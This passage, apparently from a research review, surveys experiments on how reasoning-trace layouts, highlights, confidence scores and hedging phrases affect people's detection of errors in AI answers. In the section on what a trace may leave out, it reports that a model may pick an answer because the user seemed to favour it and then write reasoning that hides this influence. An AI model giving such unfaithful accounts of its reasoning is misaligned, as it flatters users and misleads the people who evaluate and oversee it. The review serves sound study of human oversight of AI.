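Because the acceptance rate a is between 0 and 1, the detection rate d is between (A − 0.1) / 0.9 and A / 0.9, which is 84% to 95% for the graph and 71% to 82% for plain text. Students who used the graph therefore caught more errors, regardless of how many correct solutions they rejected. They also identified the step containing the error more often, which they could not have done by being suspicious of everything. But the averages would be the same if they had rejected every correct solution.

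### Explaining the conflict

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. Lim and colleagues added structure to static text, while Zhou and colleagues also added interaction. The first experiment collected about 25 judgements of wrong traces for most layouts, and the second about 280 for each format. Roughly half of the traces in most layouts of the first experiment were wrong, so a layout that made people suspicious would have caused false alarms, whereas in the second the same suspicion would have raised the score.

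The traces themselves may matter most. Zhou and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, then produced all four formats from the labelled version, so students saw the same reasoning in every format. In the other experiment, a plan could be harder to check because GPT-5 had written it less clearly.

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also kept the reasoning the same and counted both kinds of mistake. They recruited 204 people online to solve either verbal logic problems or visual puzzles, in which one picture is missing from a patterned grid. Participants first answered alone, then saw a model's reasoning as text or as a graph and could change their answer. The reasoning was wrong in 5 of the 15 problems. The model wrote it once as an *argument map*, which links each conclusion to the reasons for and against it, and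 the researchers made both displays from this map. The graph showed short phrases in boxes, and participants could point at a box to see the full wording. The text had headings and bullet points, like an ordinary chatbot answer.

On the verbal problems, when the reasoning was wrong, the graph made people 14 percentage points less likely to follow it and 13 points more likely to give the right answer. The gains came entirely from the hard problems, where they were 20 and 18 points. People did not reject right reasoning significantly more often with the graph.

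On the visual puzzles, the graph led people to reject correct reasoning more often, by 19 points, and to find the right answer less often when the reasoning was wrong, by 23 points. Like the written explanations that Cohen and colleagues tested on visual puzzles, the graph described shapes in words, which are hard to check against a picture. Participants spent 28 seconds on the graph, compared with 37 on the text, yet rated the graph more satisfying and more helpful. On the verbal problems, where the graph helped, people found it less satisfying and harder to use.

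Graphs can therefore have an advantage even when the solutions are not mostly wrong, but this depends on the task. Participants in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), which displayed a model's reasoning as a tree, also thought the tree was more valuable for analytical questions than for creative or simple factual ones.

### Steps written for the user

The model itself could perhaps also write its reasoning in a form that is easier to check. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 3.3 to reason in self-contained steps. Each step gives its goal, the premises it relies on and a partial result, so in principle a reader can judge it without remembering the rest. Clicking on part of a step highlights the earlier parts it depends on.

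In an online experiment, 80 people judged the model's answers to four arithmetic problems, using either this layout or ordinary step-by-step text. Two answers were correct, and the other two contained real mistakes by the model rather than planted ones. When people marked an answer as wrong, they explained the mistake and the model tried again from that step.

| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary steps |
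|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Successful corrections, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People rated the new layout as significantly easier and more useful. They judged fewer answers correctly with it and corrected fewer mistakes, but neither difference was significant. The sample was too small to rule out either a modest benefit or real harm, so the experiment mainly shows that better ratings don't indicate better judgement. On school arithmetic, neither group scored much above the 50% they would have got by accepting every answer. Mistakes that a model fails to detect may also be harder for people to see than planted ones.

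This layout was interactive too, so interaction alone doesn't guarantee a gain. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefit. The self-contained traces ran to about 1,090 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), compared with 345 for ordinary ones, although the count includes some hidden markup. Self-contained steps may also discourage people from looking back at the question, because a step that begins "the family has two children" seems complete to a reader who trusts it.

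So far, the clear gains have come from showing the same verbal reasoning in a better display. Experiments in which a model wrote different text for each layout found no clear gain over plain steps. This pattern rests on only four experiments, which also differed in their participants, errors and tasks.

### Cognitive load and split attention

*Cognitive load theory*, which the psychologist John Sweller and others developed to explain learning, suggests why layout could matter. People can hold only a few things in mind at once. Some of the mental effort comes from the task itself (*intrinsic load*) and some from how the material is presented (*extraneous load*). Better presentation can reduce only the extraneous load.

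One source of extraneous load is *split attention*, the need to combine information from different places. To check the third step of the ticket problem, a reader has to remember "2 × £6" while finding the number of children in the question. The split screen, summary and colours that Zhou and colleagues used all shorten that search. A plan can lengthen the search by separating a quantity from the calculation that uses it. A graph of verbal reasoning shows which premises lead to which conclusion, so readers don't have to reconstruct the links from sentences. On the visual puzzles, the graph created split attention by moving the reasoning away from the picture.

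The theory fits these results well, but none of the experiments varied split attention on its own, and people's reports of effort don't follow the predicted pattern. On the verbal problems, Wang and colleagues found that people rated the graph as more demanding than the text, although it made them better at resisting errors. Some of that effort may have gone into checking the reasoning. The benefit also seemed concentrated among people with a higher need for cognition. With the graph, these people followed wrong reasoning less often but tended to reject right reasoning more often, so part of their gain may have come from greater suspicion.

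### Traces with a hundred steps

Most of these experiments used short traces, but reasoning models can write much longer ones, even for easy questions. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 how many clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. About 65% of the steps in its trace went back over work it had already done.

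ReTrace uses a second model to divide a reasoning trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and to summarise each one. Readers can open a phase to see the original text. Eighteen people each used the raw text and two versions of this display. They described the model's strategy better with the new displays, and one of the displays also lowered their workload significantly. But 16 or 17 of the 18 judged the answer correctly in each of the three formats, so the questions were too easy to show whether the layout helps people find errors.

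*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system that searches long reasoning traces for errors and shows how they spread. It splits a trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims by searching the web and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. Red arcs run from a faulty step to the later steps that rely on it, and a more detailed view lets the reader trace the path back.

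A mathematics student with little knowledge of AI used ReasonDiag on a 97-step calculation. When she selected the final answer, a red outline showed that it depended on an earlier error. She followed the red path back to a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. In another trace, about baseball statistics, a participant found that the model had recalled a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later used it as fact. In a long block of text, the two statements may be pages apart.

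The automatic checks are unreliable. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found on average 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues accepted more false flags in order to catch more errors, expecting users to dismiss the false ones. A false flag on an early step can lead to false flags on many later ones, and such chains accounted for about 44% of the false flags. Non-experts may be unable to tell which flags are false, and may assume a red mark is correct.

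Sixteen people used the system and gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure how accurately people judged the traces. Some participants found the diagram unreadable when many lines crossed, and one said that working out why a flagged step was wrong still took a fair amount of reasoning.

### What a trace may leave out

A clear layout can make a trace look like a record of how the model thought, but the trace may not be one. Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect the factors that determined its answer. For instance, a model might choose an answer because the user seemed to favour it, then write an argument that never mentions the user's opinion, and changing the layout of that argument would not reveal the influence.

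A model's argument for a recommendation may look sound but omit the consideration that decided it, along with any evidence on the other side. An evaluator who checks the argument may still learn little about whether to trust the model's next recommendation. Such omissions matter little for a calculation that the evaluator can check in full.

A reasoning trace can contain a mistake and still lead to a correct answer, because reasoning models often make an error and correct it several steps later. Readers who reject the answer because of the first error may therefore reject a correct one.

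Many users don't see the model's full reasoning. According to a survey of providers by Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of it, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. If a summary leaves out an error, users can't find that error in it, however the summary is laid out. Tools that use a second model to divide, shorten or connect the reasoning steps can also lose or distort information.

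Reasoning can also go wrong by leaving something out. Wang and colleagues examined 60 graphs that a model had built to support wrong answers and found that ten omitted a critical piece of evidence. A graph doesn't show a constraint that the model left out, so the evaluator still has to compare the reasoning with the original question.

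## Highlighting parts of an output

An interface can colour parts of an answer without changing its wording or layout. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) uses an answer about Beyoncé's films that shows how much the choice of parts matters. According to the answer, she starred in the musical comedy *The Fighting Temptations* in 2002 with Missy Elliott, and in the documentary *Austin Powers in Goldmember* in 2003 with Foxxy Cleopatra. A Wikipedia paragraph next to the answer shows that the years are swapped and that *Goldmember* is a comedy. Missy Elliott only performed on a soundtrack single, and Foxxy Cleopatra is the character Beyoncé played.

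*Support highlights* mark the facts that an answer relies on. They might link "2002" in the answer to a Wikipedia sentence that mentions 2002 but is about a different film. This sends readers to material that seems to agree with the answer and suggests that they can skip the rest of the source. Readers have to notice the mismatch without help from the highlights.

*Warning highlights* mark only the passages that are likely to be wrong, such as "2002" and "documentary". They show readers which passages most need checking, but *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty about each passage, cautions that readers may reasonably assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. The method's uncertainty estimates are lowest for false claims that a model repeats in every answer, so a warning system based on them would leave those claims unmarked.

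*Full colouring* shades every phrase between red and green according to a factuality score. Green effectively labels a phrase as correct, so a reader who trusts the colours has little reason to check the source.

### Highlighted reasoning

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested support highlights on a model's reasoning. Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT) prompts a model to repeat the question with its key facts tagged, then tag each place in the solution that uses one of those facts. The interface shows matching tags in the same colour.

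The researchers took 120 tagged solutions to arithmetic and reading problems, half of them wrong, and made a plain copy of each by removing the tags. Sixty-three students each judged ten solutions, either all highlighted or all plain, without scratch paper or outside sources.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per solution | 62.4 | 47.3 |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
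| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights made students faster and more likely to accept right answers, but lowered the share of wrong answers they caught by 17 percentage points. The highlights raise students' overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are right. If 90% are right, accuracy rises from 78.2% to 81.5%, but students miss 45 errors per thousand answers instead of 28. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the highlights reduce total harm only when more than about 97% of the answers are right.

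The students became more inclined to accept answers (c rose from about 0.11 to 0.45, counting the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit) and, if anything, slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 1.39 to 1.14). Given how widely individual scores varied, the gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the loss on wrong answers probably isn't.

A scoring rule exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Students had two minutes per solution, and the researchers counted running out of time as rejecting the answer. The students with plain text were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their detection rate and lowered their acceptance rate. If extra time-outs explained the whole gap in acceptance and were equally common on right and wrong answers, they would affect about 7% of solutions and account for only about 3 of the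 17 points lost on wrong answers.

The colours correctly showed where each number came from, and students may have mistaken this for evidence that the model had used every number it needed. One wrong answer they accepted was to a question about how many field goals an American football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model did not highlight the last of three, and answered two. In another problem, a music festival costs ¥420, the organiser has ¥90, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the right figures but did not subtract the club's ¥84 when calculating how much money was still needed.

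Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the highlights would raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points across 17 collections of test questions, because models answer at least 80% of the questions correctly in most of these collections. They estimate a loss of about 2 points on a collection about spatial relations, where the models with highlighting were right only 59% to 72% of the time. These estimates assume that people would behave as they did in the experiment, where half of the answers were wrong. The estimates also include gains from the tagging prompt making the models more accurate, which are separate from any effect on how well people evaluate answers.

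### Highlighted reasons for a label

Support highlights did better in a simpler task. In *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) asked 200 crowd workers to judge whether a program had assigned films to the right genres. The program had read only a plot summary of each film and assigned it two or three genres, at least one of which was wrong for half of the films. Workers could click on a genre to highlight the sentences that had most influenced the program, with stronger colours for more influential sentences. Each worker used four interfaces, judging ten films with each.

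| Shown with the plot summary | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 34% | 57.7% |
| Confidence figures | 82% | 33% | 57.7% |
| Highlighted sentences | 80% | 41% | 60.4% |
| Both | 83% | 41% | 62.2% |

The detection rates follow from the reported acceptance rates and the share of films on which people agreed with the program. Highlights seem to have helped people catch more errors without rejecting more correct labels. The gain in overall accuracy was significant only when highlights were combined with confidence figures. People still agreed with the program 70% to 74% of the time, although it was right only half the time.

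Highlights can help a reader catch a wrong film label more easily than a wrong solution to an arithmetic problem. If a program labels a film as horror and the most brightly coloured sentence describes a wedding, the reader has a reason to doubt the label. A wrong arithmetic solution usually contains the same facts as a right one, so matching colours look just as convincing in both.

In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) asked 30 people with graduate-level education to judge whether the summary of a medical research article matched a topic such as immunology. Only eight had a background in biomedical science. Participants were right 63.1% of the time with highlights and a confidence figure and 60.0% without them, a difference that was not significant. With these aids, they took 120 seconds per article instead of 105, and their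 own confidence rose from 3.7 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale.

Sixteen participants said in interviews that the highlights had affected how they read, and some of them read only the highlighted sentences. Eleven thought the feature helped them finish faster, though on average people took longer. Some learned useful patterns, such as that the word "plasma" often indicates an article about blood. Qu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people often made mistakes because they ignored relevant evidence that wasn't highlighted.

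### Doubtful passages in code

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Marking the tokens it gave a low probability produces warning highlights with little computation. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared this with marking the tokens that programmers were likely to change.

Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three short programs written in 2022 by OpenAI's Codex, one without highlights and one with each of the two kinds of highlight. To find out which tokens people were likely to change, the researchers had earlier asked six other programmers to correct each program and marked the tokens that at least four of them had edited. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text.

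| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per program (limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (out of 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People worked significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. The differences in tests passed were not significant. Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit over highlighting nothing, probably because a token can be improbable without being wrong. For example, when a model names a new variable, it can choose from many good names, so each has a low probability. The highlights often fell on such names, or on ordinary words that begin a block of code. One participant called these highlights "noise" and ignored them.

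People seem to have edited the unmarked code about as much with highlights as without them. When likely edits were highlighted, they left 87% of the unmarked tokens unchanged, and the paper's averages imply that people without highlights kept about the same percentage of those tokens. People without highlights kept 79% of all tokens, but that figure includes the tokens most in need of changes. Highlighting led people to change more of the marked tokens. They kept 35% of them, compared with 54% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted.

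In one program, deleting a highlighted "0" made the code pass the tests but left a rare case unhandled. Three of the nine people who saw likely edits highlighted made this mistake, as did five of the 21 others, so the study can't show whether the highlight encouraged people to stop too early.

The better highlights were also close to ideal, because the researchers had already watched people correct the same programs. A tool for new code would have to predict the edits, and its highlights would probably be less accurate. Even with the better highlights, participants complained that they couldn't tell from a mark whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the line.

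Newer methods try to avoid flagging the trivial uncertainty about wording that single-token scores pick up. SpanUQ does this by using patterns in the model's internal activity to score whole passages, so users can check a particular claim instead of a particular word. It does not catch false claims that the model consistently makes with high confidence.

### Colouring every phrase

Do and colleagues at IBM tested several ways of showing factuality scores on the answer about Beyoncé. They asked 104 employees to rate the plain answer, then the same answer with every part coloured, with only low-scoring parts coloured, or with a number attached to each part. Each design had two versions, one scoring whole phrases and the other scoring single words or terms. The researchers assigned the scores by hand, so the colours were as accurate as they could make them.

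All six designs raised trust in the AI, from 2.6 out of 7 to between 3.2 and 3.6, although about half of the answer was wrong. Three also made the answer seem easier to check. People rated the answer easiest to check when single words had warning highlights (4.9, compared with 4.3 for the plain answer), but they preferred full colouring. Highlights in the Wikipedia paragraph, which showed where the answer came from, lowered that rating to 3.8, and some participants found them overwhelming and distracting.

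The average combines two opposite reactions. The 87 people who had rated the plain answer's accuracy as low or middling trusted the AI more after seeing its errors marked, while the 17 who had thought it accurate trusted it less. Both reactions may be sensible, since an AI that marks its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't. But everybody rated the plain version first, and the researchers did not ask people to judge accuracy again with the colours on, so the ratings don't show whether anyone caught more errors.

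*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) added a second experiment with different questions, bringing the total to 208 participants. Participants again preferred having every phrase coloured and found this easier to check than plain text. The paper recommends this design, but neither experiment measured error detection or false alarms.

If the aim is trust alone, hiding the doubtful parts of an answer works better than highlighting them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 people answers in which the doubtful content was highlighted, removed or made vague. A claim that a man moved to Paris in 1950, for example, was made vague by saying that he moved to another country in the 1950s. People trusted the AI more when it removed doubtful content or made it vague than when it highlighted either the doubtful or the factual parts, and they thought the answers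 were just as good.

Removing false statements improves an answer, so the higher trust may be partly deserved. However, people had labelled the facts in these answers as true or false, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. An automatic system would delete some true statements and leave some false ones. Evaluators could no longer restore the deleted statements, and the remaining errors would appear in a text that looked cleaner.

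Such displays may also change people's opinions only slightly and briefly. In an experiment with 5,151 people, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several indicators of confidence and sources on chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators had a small effect on what people thought of the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

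### Marks on mammograms

Radiologists have worked with warning highlights for decades. Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram that may show cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. In a 2004 study, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 readers the software and 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer. They chose many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Another 19 readers saw the same images without the software. Readers with the software found fewer cancers on average, and the gap was widest for the cancers it had not marked correctly.

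In a 2012 laboratory experiment by Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe, people without medical training searched for a faint target in a noisy image while a camera tracked their eyes. In some conditions, a simulated system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless shapes. The marks improved people's overall ability to find targets, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they missed similar targets when there were no marks at all. With the marks, they also looked at less of the image. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify objects rather than locate them, and they neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened performance.

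The early software was disappointing in ordinary clinics. Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that after seven American facilities introduced it, false alarms rose from 9.8% to 12.8% of women without cancer. The share of cancers found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues studied 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. The radiologists found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or clinics may explain part of the gap.

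Newer systems are much more accurate. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for the standard procedure, with almost no increase in false alarms. The AI also decided which mammograms needed a second reader, so the improvement wasn't due to the marks alone. But the trial shows that the neglect of unmarked places need not outweigh the benefit when the software is good enough.

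### How accurate the marks must be

Two measures of the quality of warning highlights are *coverage*, the share of errors that are highlighted, and *precision*, the share of highlights that fall on errors.

Let r be the coverage, m the chance that the evaluator catches a marked error, and u the chance that they catch an unmarked one while the highlights are on. With d as the detection rate without highlights, they help people catch more errors if

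r·m + (1 − r)·u > d

or, when u is less than m,

r > (d − u) / (m − u)

Suppose that people catch 60% of errors unaided, and that with highlights they catch 90% of marked errors but only 40% of unmarked ones. The highlights then have to mark more than 40% of the errors for people to catch more overall. If people neglect the unmarked text more and catch only 20% of the errors there, the highlights have to mark more than 57%. If people read the unmarked text as carefully as they would without highlights, marking any of the errors helps.

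The same highlighter becomes less useful as the AI improves, because its precision (the share of its marks that fall on errors) drops. For example, a highlighter might mark 75% of wrong phrases and 10% of right ones, the rates in the visual search experiment. When one phrase in ten is wrong, about 45% of its marks fall on errors. When one in a hundred is wrong, only 7% do, so the reader checks about 13 correct phrases for every error found.

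It is rational to check unmarked text less carefully, since in the first case an unmarked phrase has only a 3% chance of being wrong. But the risks add up over a long answer. If errors occur independently, about 40% of twenty-phrase answers will contain at least one error that the highlighter missed, and someone who corrects only the marked phrases will leave it in.

High precision is easier to achieve for errors that the text itself reveals. Kim and colleagues propose that software highlight contradictions within an answer. Coverage would be low, because only a quarter of the wrong explanations in their experiment contradicted themselves. That is below the 40% required in the example above, so people would catch fewer errors with these highlights than without them if they relaxed as much as in that example whenever they saw no mark.

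## Showing how uncertain the AI is

Percentages, coloured marks and phrases such as "I'm not sure" all depend on an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. Software can get this estimate from the model's token probabilities, from the model's stated confidence, or from how consistent its answers are when the same question is repeated.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions by taking the probabilities it gave to the tokens A, B, C and D and rescaling them to add up to one. For short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". A word may consist of several tokens, so scoring its confidence means combining their probabilities. Villavicencio,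 Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, did this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. If a word's three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word's confidence would be the cube root of their product, or about 0.71.

A simpler method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, even if its developer hides the token probabilities, but the ratings tend to be too high. In a study described in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, four language models and a group of people estimated how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and predicting football results, and both tended to overestimate their performance.

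The third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The benchmark in *SpanUQ* scores each claim in an answer this way:

uncertainty = contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples)

Suppose a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in 1932, and we sample 50 more answers to the same prompt. Of these, 33 give the date as 1932, 11 give another year, and 6 don't mention the opening. Leaving out those 6, the uncertainty is 11/44, or 25%, so a display would show 75% confidence. With sampling error alone, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%, so the true rates for a claim shown at 75% and another at 85% may not differ.

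Because the confidence score excludes samples that don't mention a detail, a detail gets 100% confidence if two samples support it and the other 48 don't mention it. Yet a detail that the model rarely repeats may well be invented.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Now suppose the bridge opened in 1934, but all 50 samples give 1932. The uncertainty is 0/50, and the display shows complete confidence in a false date. *SpanUQ*'s scores miss such errors because agreement only measures whether the model would give the same answer again, so drawing 500 samples wouldn't help. A model may repeat a date because the date is right or because the model learned a mistake that appears on many web pages.

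The paper's figures allow an estimate of how common the problem is. Five annotators judged 2,000 passages written by the language model Qwen3-14B and found 18.6% of them wrong. Splitting the agreement scores at 50% matched their judgements on 89.4% of passages, and 22.3% of the passages with high uncertainty were correct. These figures imply that about 40% of the wrong passages had the support of most of the relevant samples. A display based on agreement would have presented these passages as more likely right than wrong. The share of wrong passages repeated in every sample must be smaller.

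The blind spot also affects how researchers compare the methods. *SpanUQ* trains a small add-on that reads the model's internal activity and predicts the agreement score without drawing any samples. The paper tests this add-on and several other methods in two ways. The first test measures how well each method predicts agreement among 20 samples, using the area under the curve (guessing scores 0.5). The second test discards the 20% of passages with the highest uncertainty and counts how many of the remaining passages people judged to be wrong.

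| Method | Predicting agreement | Wrong passages among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No score (random choice) | 0.50 | 18.6% |
| Probability of "true" | 0.53 | 16.8% |
| Model's own statement | 0.59 | 16.4% |
| Token probabilities | 0.60 | 15.2% |
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.81 | 16.1% |
| *SpanUQ* add-on | 0.94 | 10.5% |

Agreement among ten samples looks far better than token probabilities in the first test and slightly worse in the second. The first test favours agreement, since one set of samples naturally predicts another. But agreement was at a disadvantage in the second test because it gave each whole response one score, while token probabilities scored each passage.

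Asking for the probability of "true" was almost useless here, because the model rated 94% of its claims as true. The same method worked well for Steyvers and colleagues, who got an area of 0.78 on trivia questions with a version of GPT-4o. They chose questions that covered the whole range of confidence, which makes right and wrong answers easier to separate. A method that works on one model and set of questions may therefore fail on another.

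### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. If a chatbot is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it marks "70%" are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average confidence in group k − share right in group k|

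Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total.

Good calibration is not enough to make a display useful. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a display that always shows "70%" is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives the evaluator no idea which answers to check. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. With f as the stated probability and o as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

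Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Lower scores are better, and an AI that always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. In the invented example below, the AI answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions. It gets 95% of the easy ones right and 45% of the hard ones.

| Display | Shown on easy questions | Shown on hard questions | ECE | Brier score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
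| Constant | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Accurate | 95% | 45% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

The constant and overconfident displays have the same Brier score but should be used in opposite ways. The overconfident display works as well as the accurate one for choosing which half of the answers to check, but someone who takes its "80%" literally accepts answers that are wrong more often than right.

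### What people infer from the answer alone

Most chatbot answers don't include a numerical confidence level, so readers judge it from the wording. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers do this. In the first part of the study, 122 people read answers with ordinary explanations by GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities.

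People were much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, which covered subjects such as physics and law. The models are old, but readers would face the same problem with any model that writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

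In the second part, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the phrase.

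The researchers varied the phrases regardless of how confident the model was. They then selected the cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence, to simulate a chatbot that hedges when it should. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could rely only on their own knowledge and the explanation, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one.

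Prompting a model to sound unsure can also damage its explanation. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity as what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. When told to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### Hedging in words

People often find words more natural than numbers, but small differences in wording can matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after various opening phrases, with 25 people in each experiment. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The 28-point gap between the near-synonyms "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be partly chance, because the samples were so small. Research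 on verbal probability has also found that people differ widely in how they interpret phrases like "very confident".

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges in an AI's replies change the mistakes people make. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could all search the web. Most also saw replies from a fictitious AI search engine that was wrong half of the time. Two groups saw half of the replies hedged, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

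| Share of questions people answered correctly | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, replies without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, replies with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, replies without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, replies with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People whose AI search engine hedged in the first person were significantly more accurate overall (72.8%) than people whose AI never hedged (63.9%). With impersonal hedges, accuracy was 67.9%, not significantly higher than with no hedges. People without the AI reached 74.2%, so first-person hedges undid most, but not all, of the harm from the unreliable AI.

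The hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own web search for 34% of the hedged replies and 23% of the others. The hedges can't have helped by identifying errors, because the researchers placed them at random and a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

Random placement also lets us estimate when a hedge is worth adding. The first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. By the break-even formula, it raises accuracy on answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right (8.4 / 11.4). The threshold for the impersonal hedge is about 57%. These estimates are rough because the standard errors in this part of the study are large. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold for the first-person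 hedge rises to about 97%, and a cautious developer would hedge almost every answer. People would then presumably stop noticing the hedges, but a session of eight questions is too short to test this.

Hedging some answers might also make people trust the others more, by suggesting that the AI would have warned them if it were unsure. There was little sign of this in the first-person group, which caught more errors in unhedged replies than people whose AI never hedged. The impersonal group caught errors in unhedged replies no more often than people whose AI never hedged.

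The two kinds of hedge may lead people to blame different things for the uncertainty. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 with no hedges), which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges to designers based on this experiment, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's users. One of its examples, "I am 60% confident that", includes a number, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

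### What people think "85% confident" means

Numbers are more precise than words, but readers may not know what a number refers to. For *When Should I Trust This?*, researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta showed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 several designs for confidence displays. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence".

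But they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

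How readers interpret a confidence figure affects whether they check the answer. Suppose an AI gives an answer containing 20 claims and labels it "85% confident". Readers who take this as the chance that the whole answer is right will think there are probably no errors to find. Readers who take it as the share of claims that are accurate will expect three errors and should look for them. Readers who think it means the AI has already checked the answer will see no point in checking it themselves.

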